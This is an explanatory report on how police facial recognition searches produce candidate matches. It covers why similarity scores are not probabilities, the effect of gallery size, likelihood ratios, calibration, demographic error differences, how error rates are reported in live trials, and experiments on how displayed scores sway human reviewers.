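# Showing uncertainty in facial recognition results and training people to question them

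## How a facial recognition search produces a candidate and who reviews it

Facial recognition software measures how similar two pictures of faces are. Police use it mostly to identify unknown people. They start with an image of the person, from a security camera or a witness's phone, and the software compares it with a large collection of photographs of people whose names the police already have. The search returns people who look like the person in the image, and a human must then decide whether any of them is that person.

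British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the national facial recognition system, against roughly 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports 252,798 such searches for 2024. It gives a smaller collection, of over 16.5 million facial records, perhaps because it counts records rather than images. These searches are retrospective, meaning that police run them on a stored image after the event. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past, and the system alerts officers nearby.

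A wrong candidate does little harm if someone rejects it in time, but otherwise police may arrest an innocent person. The practical questions are what information the output should contain so that its reader does not mistake a resemblance for an identification, and what police should train and require that reader to do with the output.

### From a camera still to a name

Suppose a ceiling camera films a man robbing a shop. An investigating officer collects the footage, picks a frame that shows the man's face, and sends this frame, called the probe image, to a colleague trained in facial recognition searches. The choice of frame matters a good deal because the software works best when the subject faces a good camera at close range in good light, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains. Footage of a robbery may not meet these conditions.

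The algorithm then works in three steps. A detector finds the face in the frame, then straightens, crops and shrinks it to a small square, typically 112 to 256 pixels a side. A neural network turns the pixels of that square into a list of numbers, called the template. Developers train the network on many varied photographs of many people, so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates despite changes in light, pose, expression and age. Finally, a comparator takes two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score.

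Developers often scale this score to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability, but it isn't one. Converting it into a probability requires further data on how often different people reach the same score. A sample candidate list in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the US government's standards institute, ranks "Pat" first with a score of 3.142 and "Bob" second with 2.998. Neither score can be a probability because both exceed 1, but some readers might mistake them for probabilities if the developer rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

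The system compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in the gallery, the database of known people. It ranks the photographs by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the algorithm used in Britain's Police National Database, assumed lists of up to 200 candidates but noted that operational lists may be somewhat shorter.

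The colleague who ran the search then goes through the list and can pick a candidate, pick nobody, or decide that an image is too poor to support any decision. If the colleague believes there is a match, the investigating officer receives the name and photograph, makes additional checks and continues the investigation. The *Summary* describes the result as intelligence, not evidence, and investigators must look for corroboration before they act on it. Many police forces call such a result an investigative lead.

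### Verification, identification and the empty list

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification, or one-to-one comparison. Someone claims an identity, and the software makes one comparison and checks whether the score clears a threshold. A police search is identification, or one-to-many comparison. There is no claimed identity to check, so the software compares the image with every photograph in the gallery.

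The difference is large because small error rates add up over many comparisons. Suppose an algorithm has a false match rate of one in a million, so that one in a million pairs of different people scores above the threshold. That is excellent for unlocking a phone. But in a gallery of 180,000 photographs, a search for someone who is not there would return at least one person about one time in six. In a gallery of 19 million, it would return 19 people on average. This calculation treats comparisons as independent, which they are not with real faces, but larger galleries do tend to produce more false matches. Testers of search systems therefore report a separate figure, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone above the threshold.

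When the suspect is not in the gallery, the search results depend on the list length and threshold that the operators set. In the scheme that NIST sets out for investigations after a crime, the threshold is zero and the system returns a fixed number of candidates. Every search for someone who is not in the gallery therefore returns only wrong candidates, which makes the false positive identification rate 100%. If the suspects in half of a police force's searches are missing from the gallery, the top candidate is wrong in at least half of all its searches, however accurate the algorithm is.

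With a threshold above zero, the system can return an empty list, but it also drops some correct candidates. The National Physical Laboratory measured both effects on a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With the threshold at 0.9, none of the 3,914 searches for people not in the gallery returned a candidate, but the share of searches that put the right person first fell from 99.9% to 91.9%. At 0.8, false candidates reappeared in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, compared with 0.4% of those for Black men who were not in it.

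These figures somewhat overstate the system's accuracy. The probes were mostly good photographs of 401 volunteers, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the real gallery is roughly a hundred times larger. Poor stills also tend to lower the correct person's score, so in practice a strict threshold probably reduces the rate of correct matches by more than eight percentage points.

British police have tried this trade-off on live cases. Citing police chiefs' documents, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs raised the national threshold after learning in September 2024 that the system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change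 the following month. The percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, which one would want to know before taking either side. Officials would not tell the reporters which threshold the system uses now.

### Three readers of one result

The "human in the loop" can be up to three people. Each forms a belief about whether the candidate is the suspect, and they work from different material.

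The facial reviewer screens the candidate list, usually quickly and with limited training. In Britain this is the operator who runs the search on the Police National Database. The reviewer sees the probe next to a long row of ranked faces and, in some systems, a score or verbal label for each. *Handling facial image search requests from within the Home Office* (Home Office, 2026) describes an immigration database in which the software marks each potential match High, Medium or Low. The guidance calls this label an indicator that is "not definitive", and tells officers to satisfy themselves that there is a match and to confirm the decision with another officer.

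A facial examiner is a specialist who compares two faces slowly, feature by feature, and documents their reasoning, sometimes for a court. A reviewer normally discards most of the candidates first, then sends the examiner the probe and the one or few that remain. NIST assumes this division of labour, but it is not universal. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a process in which the operator passes a match straight to the investigating officer.

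The investigator has the most power over the candidate but the least information about the search. They receive one name, one custody photograph and word that a trained colleague considers it a match. The reviewer normally doesn't pass on the runner-up, who may have scored almost as high. British procedure also asks the investigator to compare the faces. This second check is useful, but the investigator already knows the reviewer's conclusion, and may also know that the candidate lives near the crime scene or has a record for robbery. Those details are relevant to the investigation but have no bearing on whether two faces have the same features, and they can still sway the person comparing them.

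The British police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Most people can recognize a brother or a colleague in terrible footage, which misleads them about how well they would do with a stranger. They have seen the familiar face tired, laughing, badly lit and ten years younger, so they have learned how it varies. A viewer comparing two photographs of unfamiliar faces lacks that experience. Even photographs of the same person differ with the camera, the light, the angle of the head and the person's age, so the viewer must guess whether those causes explain all the differences or whether the photographs show two people. The viewer can mistake one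 person for two, or two people for one.

A database search makes the task even harder. Two strangers picked at random usually look quite different, so they are easy to tell apart. The wrong candidates on a list are the closest look-alikes an algorithm could find among millions of faces, so a reviewer who scores well on random pairs may do much worse on a real list. The reviewer's check is also less independent of the algorithm than it appears, because faces similar enough to get a high score will often look similar to a human too.

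Human reviewers are needed most for the images that are hardest to judge. NIST estimated that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranks the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human must decide. That estimate comes from 2018 algorithms, and better ones have surely reduced the share. But the remaining cases will tend to be dark, blurred or old pictures, and human reviewers also make more mistakes on poor images. NIST advised collecting high-resolution photographs from several angles, which often show the ear, and keeping them for the reviewer even if the algorithm needs only a small frontal copy.

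### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In a facial recognition search, a reviewer might notice that the candidate's ears don't match the suspect's but blame the camera angle because the software ranked him first. An investigator might hear a plausible alibi and not check it. The bias is less visible when people choose among the faces on the list without seriously considering that the suspect might not be on it.

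When the suspect is in the gallery and the picture is good, the top candidate is nearly always the right one, and a reviewer who distrusted it would make more mistakes. Relying on the software is therefore not in itself a bias. But a search for someone who is not in the gallery produces a list that looks much the same, and relying on the software then leads to a wrong name. The reviewer usually cannot tell beforehand which kind of search it is. Printing a warning such as "not definitive" is reasonable, but only an experiment can show whether it changes anyone's decision.

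### Reading sensitivity and response criterion

Experiments on face matching usually show people a series of paired images and ask whether each pair shows the same person or different people. Pairs that show one person are called mated, and pairs that show two people are called non-mated. The share of correct answers is a poor summary of the results because it combines how well a person can tell mated from non-mated pairs with how ready that person is to answer "same". Psychologists use a separate number to measure each.

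H is the share of mated pairs that a reviewer calls "same", and F is the share of non-mated pairs that the reviewer wrongly calls "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is d' = z(H) − z(F), and the response criterion is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A d' of zero means the reviewer does no better than guessing. The reviewer leans towards answering "same" if c is negative and "different" if it is positive.

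Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | "Same" on mated pairs (H) | "Same" on non-mated pairs (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 93% | 16% | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Ben finds more of the true matches than Anna but accepts almost twice as many wrong ones. Although they are equally good at telling faces apart, he says "same" more readily. If a training course made Ben perform like Anna, its organisers could truthfully report that it had nearly halved his false identifications, even though it had only made him more cautious. He would also miss more of the guilty. A course that made him perform like Carla would improve his skill, because he would accept fewer wrong candidates without losing any right ones.

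Caution may still be worthwhile if a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed lead. Automation bias can also appear in these numbers as a shift in the criterion, with reviewers becoming more willing to answer "same" whenever the software favours a candidate, whether or not the software is right.

With a d' of 2, Anna would wrongly accept about three candidates from a list of twenty that doesn't include the suspect, if she judged each one as she judges a test pair. The chance that she would reject all twenty is about 3%. A real reviewer compares the candidates with one another and puts forward at most one, which reduces false matches. But real candidates are also look-alikes, which makes them harder to reject.

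## What a similarity score means and how its uncertainty can be stated

Suppose a reviewer sees the score 0.73 beside a candidate's photograph. The score shows that the algorithm found the two faces alike. But the chance that the candidate is the suspect also depends on three things the score does not show: how often photographs of two different people score that high, how often two photographs of the same person do, and how many photographs the system searched.

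### Mated and non-mated scores

Testers find out what an algorithm's scores mean by running it on photographs of people whose identities they know. They plot the scores of many mated and non-mated pairs. Mated pairs mostly score high and non-mated pairs mostly score low, so the plot shows two humps that overlap in the middle. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), a study of five commercial services including Amazon's Rekognition, treats this shape as normal for the "confidence scores" that such services return.

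A threshold divides both score distributions. The false match rate is the share of non-mated scores above the threshold, and the share of mated scores below it is the proportion of true matches missed.

If an algorithm's mated scores formed a bell curve around 0.70 and its non-mated scores formed one around 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 38% of mated pairs would score 0.73 or more, but only one non-mated pair in 17 million would. In practice, twins, relatives and look-alikes produce more high non-mated scores than a bell curve predicts, and those scores matter most in a search.

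### Why an "85% match" is not an 85% chance

A developer can multiply every score by 100 and add a percent sign, or stretch the scale so that most mated pairs score above 90. Neither step changes the order of the candidates or the strength of the evidence. An 85% chance of identity, by contrast, means that about 85 of every 100 candidates with that result should be the right person. That proportion depends on the size of the gallery and on how often the people police search for are in it, but the comparator uses neither fact when it computes a score from two templates.

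Scores from different algorithms are not comparable. *Likelihood Ratios for Deep Neural Networks in Face Comparison* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and Worring, 2020) studied three open-source systems. Two of them, OpenFace and FaceNet, return a distance, so a low number means that the faces are alike. The third, SeetaFace, returns a similarity, so a low number means that they are not alike. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video by multimodal feature* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores belong to one version of one algorithm. Even an update can change the scale, so a police force that upgrades its software cannot assume that a score of 0.8 still means what it did before.

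An early public dispute over such a percentage began in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It kept the default setting, which reported matches with a "confidence" of at least 80%. The software matched 28 members to photographs of other people. Nearly 40% of them were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for tasks such as recognising objects in social media pictures, and that it recommended 99% for police work. It then ran its own test at 99% against more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches.

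Both results can be true because the tests used different thresholds. The ACLU showed what happened when a customer kept the default threshold. Amazon showed that a stricter one could remove the errors, though stricter thresholds usually miss more true matches. Neither percentage was the probability that a match was correct. If 80% confidence had meant at least an 80% chance of being correct, at most one in five matches would be expected to be wrong. All 28 were wrong because the people searched for were not in the gallery.

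### The effect of gallery size

The ACLU's test involved over 13 million comparisons, so the software made roughly one false match per 480,000 comparisons. It still returned a wrong person for one member of Congress in 19. The expected number of wrong photographs per search is the size of the gallery multiplied by the false match rate. In the earlier example of 19 million photographs and a rate of one in a million, that is 19. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of a search returning no wrong photographs would be about six in a billion. For only one search in 100 to return a wrong person from that gallery, the false match rate would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

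Whether the comparisons are independent affects the chance of an empty list more than it affects the average of 19. If a look-alike has been in custody ten times, all ten photographs may clear the threshold, so some searches return many false matches and others none. A more serious problem is that testers often measure the false match rate on random pairs, including pairs of a man and a woman. If the suspect is a man and most of the people in the gallery are men, the true rate in his search will be higher than the measured one.

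This arithmetic also limits what tests on small galleries can prove. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in its gallery, making about 700 million comparisons, and none returned anyone at a threshold of 0.9. By the usual 95% limit, the false match rate could still be as high as about one in 235 million. At that rate, about 8% of searches against 19 million photographs would put a wrong person on the list. The real uncertainty is larger because the same volunteers' faces recur in many of the comparisons.

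### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists state the strength of a score by comparing the heights of the two humps at that score. They call the result a likelihood ratio:

LR(s) = probability density of score s for mated pairs ÷ probability density of score s for non-mated pairs

For the imaginary algorithm, the two curves are equally high at a score of 0.45, so the ratio is 1 and the score favours neither explanation. At 0.40 the ratio is about one twelfth, which favours the explanation that the photographs show two different people. At 0.73 the ratio is about 1.2 million, so that score is about 1.2 million times more probable if the photographs show one person than if they show two.

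The false match rate cannot replace this calculation. A score of at least 0.73 occurs in 38% of mated pairs and one in 17 million non-mated pairs. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 6.6 million, which is over five times too high because it covers all scores from 0.73 up, including much stronger results than the one the reviewer has.

An analyst has to estimate both distributions of scores, and *Automated face recognition in forensic science* reviews methods for doing so. The analyst collects pairs of pictures that resemble those in the case and whose identities are known, runs the same algorithm on them, and fits one curve to the scores for pairs showing the same person and another to the scores for pairs showing different people. Some models use several pictures of the suspect to build the first curve. Others use pictures of people in general, which is the only option when no further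 pictures of the suspect exist. According to the review, these generic models are harder to defend in court because nothing in them is specific to the suspect.

The choice of comparison data can greatly change a likelihood ratio. *Biometric score calibration for forensic face recognition* compares ratios calculated from differently chosen data for speaker, face and fingerprint systems, and finds that they vary significantly. An expert who reports a ratio should therefore say whose faces were used to calculate it. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* argues that a similarity score also does not account for how typical a face is. If two pairs of photographs have the same score, but one pair shows an ordinary face that many local men share and the other shows a very unusual face, the second match is better evidence.

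### Calibration and validation

A likelihood ratio is calibrated if it matches what happens in tests. For example, a reported ratio of 1,000 should occur 1,000 times as often among mated pairs as among non-mated pairs. Researchers developed much of this approach for comparing voices. The 2012 round of NIST's speaker recognition tests was the first to require participants to submit likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions, according to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013).

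By this definition, no more than one non-mated pair in 1,000 can receive a ratio of 1,000 or higher in a calibrated system, and no more than one in a million can receive a ratio of a million or higher. If testing finds more, the system's ratios overstate the evidence. But in a gallery of 19 million, even a perfectly calibrated system could give up to 19 wrong photographs a ratio of a million or more.

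The standard summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs]

Cllr is 1 for a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no information, and approaches 0 for a perfect system. The logarithms penalise confident mistakes heavily. For a non-mated pair, a ratio of 2 adds about 1.6 to the total for the second average, while a ratio of a million adds about 20. Analysts also draw Tippett plots, which show what share of mated and non-mated pairs exceed each likelihood ratio, so a court can see how often strong results supported the wrong conclusion.

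Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues used Cllr to compare ways of calibrating scores from surveillance video. They chose reference pairs at random, by attributes shared with the case images, such as glasses or a turned head, or by matching image quality. They checked the results against a proficiency test taken by 18 people. They also found that sharpening the faces first with CodeFormer, an AI tool that restores blurred faces, made the likelihood ratios less reliable. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) warn in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* that such tools can invent plausible details that were never in the scene. They also describe a general move towards likelihood ratios in forensic face comparison.

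### Words for likelihood ratios

Experts often replace the number with a phrase such as "strong support", but these phrases do not have fixed meanings. "Strong support" means a ratio of 10,000 to 1,000,000 on one European scale and 1,000 to 10,000 on a British one (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026, *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*).

They then tested whether examiners' verbal conclusions match their results. Using comparisons for which the truth was known, they modelled examiners' answers to each pair as a bell curve on a hidden scale of support, with cut-off points between the verbal categories. They added the curves for all mated pairs and, separately, for all non-mated pairs, then used the two resulting distributions to compute a likelihood ratio for each pair.

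In one dataset, 30 of 57 examiners chose "strong support for same person" for the most convincing pair, but its likelihood ratio was only about 27. A direct count from the same data, without the model, gives nearly the same ratio. Examiners chose that label, the strongest one, in 158 of 684 judgements of mated pairs and 4 of 456 judgements of non-mated pairs, so the rate was about 26 times as high for mated pairs. In two European tests, the highest ratio was about 50, and 93% of examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher one.

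Aggadi and colleagues pooled results from many examiners, so stronger wording may be justified for an unusually good one, and some of the tests used deliberately hard pairs. Yet the highest ratio in any of their datasets was 506, well below 10,000. These ratios come from human judgements rather than algorithm scores, but software that attaches "strong support" to a candidate would need the same check, which borrowing a scale from DNA evidence would not provide.

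### The chance that a candidate is right

A likelihood ratio still does not give the chance that the candidate is the suspect. For that, the reviewer needs a starting probability. Let p be the probability that the suspect is somewhere in the gallery, and N the number of people in it. If each person is equally likely beforehand, any one of them has a starting probability of p/N. Suppose that one candidate scores high, with likelihood ratio LR, and that the low scores rule out everyone else. Two explanations remain. Either this candidate is the suspect, with weight (p/N) × LR, or the suspect is not in the gallery, with weight 1 − p. So:

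chance that the candidate is right = (p/N)LR / [(1 − p) + (p/N)LR]

With 19 million people in the gallery, the results are:

| Likelihood ratio | Suspect in gallery with probability 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |
| 100 million | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 billion | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |

Even a ratio of a million gives the candidate only a 5% chance of being the suspect if the suspect is as likely as not to be in the gallery. In a smaller gallery of 180,000, the same ratio would give 85%. The same two photographs, with the same score, could therefore correctly be labelled "5%" in one search and "85%" in another.

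The formula assumes that low scores rule out everyone else, so it can overstate the candidate's chance of being the suspect. At 0.73, it gives the imaginary algorithm's candidate a 6% chance. But 62% of that algorithm's mated pairs score below 0.73, so the real suspect could easily be further down the list. Allowing for this reduces the chance to about 4%. A strong runner-up also lowers the top candidate's chance. If two candidates both have a ratio of a billion, neither has more than a 50% chance, which is a good reason to tell the investigator about both.

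Other evidence multiplies the odds. A fact 1,000 times more probable if the candidate is the suspect, and found independently of the search, would raise a 5% chance to 98%. An alibi 100 times more probable if the candidate is innocent would reduce a 98% chance to about 34%. Equal starting probabilities are also unrealistic, because someone who lives near the shop is more likely to have robbed it than someone who lives 300 miles away. Investigators can use that information, but they should not count it twice, as would happen if it had already influenced the reviewer's comparison of the faces.

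The hardest figure to obtain is a rate as low as one in several billion, because testers can show directly that photographs of different people reach a given score that rarely only by making billions of comparisons. Photographs of 50,000 people give about 1.25 billion non-mated pairs, but each face appears in nearly 50,000 of them, so a few unusual faces may determine the result. When a score lies beyond those that testers have observed, a very high likelihood ratio depends mostly on the shape of the curve they chose to fit.

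### Why one conversion does not fit every face

The distributions of mated and non-mated scores can each shift. A blurred still or a long gap between two photographs of the same person usually lowers mated scores. Non-mated scores can be higher in groups whose faces the algorithm separates less well, often because its training data included few such faces. The table shows both shifts for the imaginary algorithm.

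| Photographs | Centre of mated scores | Centre of non-mated scores | LR at 0.50 | LR at 0.73 | Wrong photographs expected at 0.73 or more among 19 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs | 0.70 | 0.20 | 12 | 1,200,000 | 1 |
| Poor stills | 0.50 | 0.20 | 90 | 89,000 | 1 |
| Good photographs, group the algorithm separates less well | 0.70 | 0.25 | 3 | 96,000 | 15 |

If an analyst calibrated the system only on good photographs, it would overstate a score of 0.73 on a poor still thirteenfold. At 0.50 it would make the opposite mistake, because mated pairs with poor stills often score 0.50 and mated pairs of good photographs rarely do. For the group in the last row, it would overstate both scores and return about 15 times as many wrong photographs. (The last column assumes that everyone in the gallery belongs to the relevant group, which exaggerates the difference in a mixed one.)

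According to NIST, a low score can result from comparing two different people or from a poor picture of the same person. A reviewer should therefore not treat a low score as proof that the police have the wrong person. When NIST inspected the few searches that even the best algorithms of 2018 failed, it listed long gaps between photographs, injured faces and poor images among the main causes.

Error rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. In NIST tests, an algorithm from Cognitec misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition*. The highest false match rate, 0.538%, was for West African women aged 65 to 99. At that rate, a search against 10,000 photographs of such women would return about 54 false matches. Police in New South Wales had used Cognitec software since 2011 without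 buying its later updates, and switched it off without giving a reason.

In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested using the same curve to convert everyone's similarity scores to probabilities. On a benchmark of 24,000 pairs of photographs from four ethnic groups, the curve overestimated the chance that a match between Asian faces was correct and underestimated it for white faces. Adjusting the shared curve cannot fix this, because the pairs would stay in the same order. Using a separate curve for each ethnic group would not be enough, because the error also varies within groups.

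Their alternative uses both the distance between two templates and where the pair lies in the algorithm's template space. It needs no ethnic labels. With one widely used algorithm, a version of the method raised the share of true matches found at a false match rate of one in 1,000 from 61.7% to 64.9%. On another benchmark, a more flexible version lowered that share from 62.9% to 44.7%, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from. These results are little guide to performance on police galleries, because a false match rate of one in 1,000 would mean 19,000 wrong photographs per search of 19 million. The probabilities also depend on the mix of mated and non-mated pairs in the benchmark and would need recalculating for a real search.

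*DenseFace* (2026) also tries to reduce bias by accounting for how crowded a region of template space is. It represents each face as a spread of possible templates instead of a single point, and scores two faces by how well their spreads agree. The result is still a score on its own scale, which a reviewer could read as a likelihood ratio only after calibration.

Measures of image quality can also be mistaken for probabilities. *TransFIRA+* (2026) estimates how recognizable an image is by comparing its similarity to other images of the same person with its similarity to the nearest wrong person. It then "calibrates" these values with an S-shaped curve, but only to weight each video frame when the software combines several. The calibrated values lie between 0 and 1 but are not probabilities, and displaying them beside a candidate could easily mislead a reader.

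### Uncertainty as a longer list

A system can also respond to uncertainty by changing the number of candidates it returns. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (Siddiqui and Rafi, 2026) describes software that lets the user set a maximum risk of missing the right person, such as 5%. The software estimates how uncertain each search is and lengthens the list accordingly. To choose how much to lengthen it, the software runs test searches and adds a safety margin of √[ln(1/δ) / 2n] to the observed miss rate, where n is the number of test searches and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a 5% limit with 90% confidence, a system would need 461 test searches even if all of them found the right person.

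On photographs of Indian film actors, which resembled its training data, the method needed lists of about 10 images to keep the risk at 5%. On surveillance-type images it needed lists of 226 to 409 images, depending on the network and on whether the software first restored the faces. With the better network, restoration reduced the average list only from 227 images to 226, although Siddiqui and Rafi present it as one of their main contributions.

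A list that grows from 10 to 226 is a fairly clear sign to a reviewer that the picture is poor. But the guarantee covers only the risk of leaving out a person who is in the gallery, and a longer list contains more look-alikes. The guarantee also assumes that future searches resemble the test searches. A force that calibrated the software on clear photographs and then used it on bad footage would lose the guarantee.

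### One candidate in nine forms

The nine displays in the table could all describe the same search result, in which the imaginary candidate from earlier has a score of 0.73. In this example, the photographs are good, the gallery holds 19 million people, and half of the suspects that police search for are in it.

| Form | What the reviewer might see | What the reviewer cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
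| Raw score | 0.73 | Which scale the algorithm uses, and how often strangers score this high |
| Percentage | "73% match" | That the chance of identity is about 4% |
| False match rate at that score | "One in 17 million pairs of strangers score this high" | That a search of 19 million will find about one such stranger |
| Likelihood ratio with verbal scale | "1.2 million; extremely strong support" | How improbable this candidate was beforehand, and which faces the analyst used for calibration |
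| Colour band | Green, or "High" | Where the developer put the boundary, and how far this candidate is from it |
| Past frequency of error | "96 of 100 earlier candidates with similar scores were wrong" | Whether the earlier searches resembled this one, and how police established the truth |
| Quality warning | "Image quality: good" | Whether the candidate is the suspect or a look-alike photographed equally well |
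| No number | The photograph alone | Whether the score was strong or weak |
| "No reliable candidate" | An empty list | That someone scored 0.73, and might be the suspect |

The past frequency of error comes closest to what a reviewer wants to know, because it already includes the effects of the gallery and of suspects who are not in it. It is also the hardest to produce, because police would have to record the outcomes of many searches and find out independently of the match whether each candidate was the right person. If they counted a candidate as right because an investigator accepted him, the display would present earlier mistakes as evidence of accuracy. They would need many searches because even 30 past candidates without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

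The likelihood ratio works better for a specialist who has to combine the comparison with other evidence. A reviewer who sees it alone will probably read "1.2 million" as near certainty, so the display should also give the size of the gallery and the number of wrong people expected to score as high. The empty list avoids that misreading but depends entirely on the threshold. Experiments are needed to test whether any of these forms improves reviewers' decisions.

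### Choosing a denominator

Published error rates depend on the denominator. In 2026 police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition from marked vans. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* quotes interim results of 8 incorrect alerts among more than 905,000 scans. The police put the error rate at 0.0009%. But there were only 209 alerts, so 3.8% of the alerts were wrong.

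Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, its page on the trial, now gives the final results: 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts, or "0.00065%" of faces scanned. A third calculation uses the number of comparisons. The police compared passers-by with a watchlist of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, so if every deployment used the full list, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons.

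| The 9 incorrect alerts divided by | Error rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,380,882 scans | 0.00065% | How likely is a scan to produce a wrong alert? |
| 292 alerts | 3.1% | How often is an alert wrong? |
| About 5.5 billion comparisons | About one in 600 million | How often does the algorithm confuse one passer-by with one person on the list? |

All three are correct, but an officer about to stop someone needs the second. The rate per scan is a poor guide to the reliability of an alert because nearly everyone who walks past a van triggers no alert. If all 292 alerts had been wrong, the error rate per scan would still have been only 0.02%. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* confusingly calls 0.00065% a "false match rate", a term that normally refers to comparisons.

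Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia would base the error rate on the 122 people arrested instead. He said the rate would only be known once they had been through the courts, and would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. Court outcomes would help check the arrests but not the algorithm, since a court may acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly. The police commissioner said that none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested.

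The same choice of denominator appears in Britain. Essex Police recorded one incorrect alert in 383,356 scans, which Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* describes as 99.9997% accuracy. But there were only 61 alerts, so 1.6% of alerts were wrong. At the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists an incorrect alert rate of zero for a three-day deployment that scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. With so few scans, the true incorrect alert rate could be as high as about 0.15% per scan, and with no alerts, the deployment doesn't show how often an alert would be right. None of these rates includes wanted people the system missed.

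## Experiments on showing reviewers the algorithm's score or decision

Psychologists have tested only a few of these displays, mostly on members of the public who compared pairs of faces. In some experiments the score or label came from a real and accurate algorithm, while in others the researchers invented it. Experiments with invented output can show how far people follow a machine, but they can detect only harm, because following the output cannot improve people's answers on average. Experiments in which the output is always right can detect benefit but not harm. Much of the disagreement over whether reviewers should see scores comes from comparing results from these different kinds of experiment.

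### Random scores in a simulated search

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, simulated a police search with 149 American adults recruited online. Each participant saw a surveillance image of a robber, taken from a real investigation, and three candidates whom facial recognition software had supposedly found. The candidates were actually similar-looking men, presumably innocent, whom the researchers had found by searching the web. Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the robber, from 1 to 7, then picked one as the robber or answered "none of them".

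The researchers showed each candidate with a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate's likeness at an average of 4.21 when the score was 98, 3.58 when it was 90 and 3.20 when it was 84. The random scores therefore changed the perceived likeness of a face by up to about one point. They accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings, leaving aside differences between participants (partial eta squared = 0.10).

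Their choices did not follow their ratings. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 38 chose the candidate with a score of 98, 35 the one with 90, and 37 the one with 84. With so few choices, the true share for the top score could be from about 26% to 43%, so the result rules out a large effect on decisions but not a modest one.

In a second task, the same people saw a different robber and three other candidates, each with a randomly assigned biographical detail instead of a score. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. This time the details did affect people's choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man with the convictions, 22 the prisoner and 19 the Coast Guard veteran. The prisoner could not have committed the robbery, but Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed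 he had been in prison and missed the date. The effect of the biographies on likeness ratings was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The experiment does not establish that a criminal record sways people more than a score does, because the two tasks differed in more than the information on display. All the faces in the score task were White, all those in the biography task were Black, and most of the participants were White. The scores were also all high, and no group saw the same faces without scores, so the experiment could not show whether three high scores made people more likely to pick somebody. In the score task 74% picked an innocent man, compared with 57% in the biography task. The scores might explain that difference, but the White candidates had also looked somewhat more like the robber in their task in a pilot test.

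A referee of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* objected that the participants had no training, did each task only once, and had no chance to learn how reliable the software was. The referee also criticised keeping inattentive people in the sample. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so it does not explain the shift in ratings, but it makes the lack of a shift in choices less informative.

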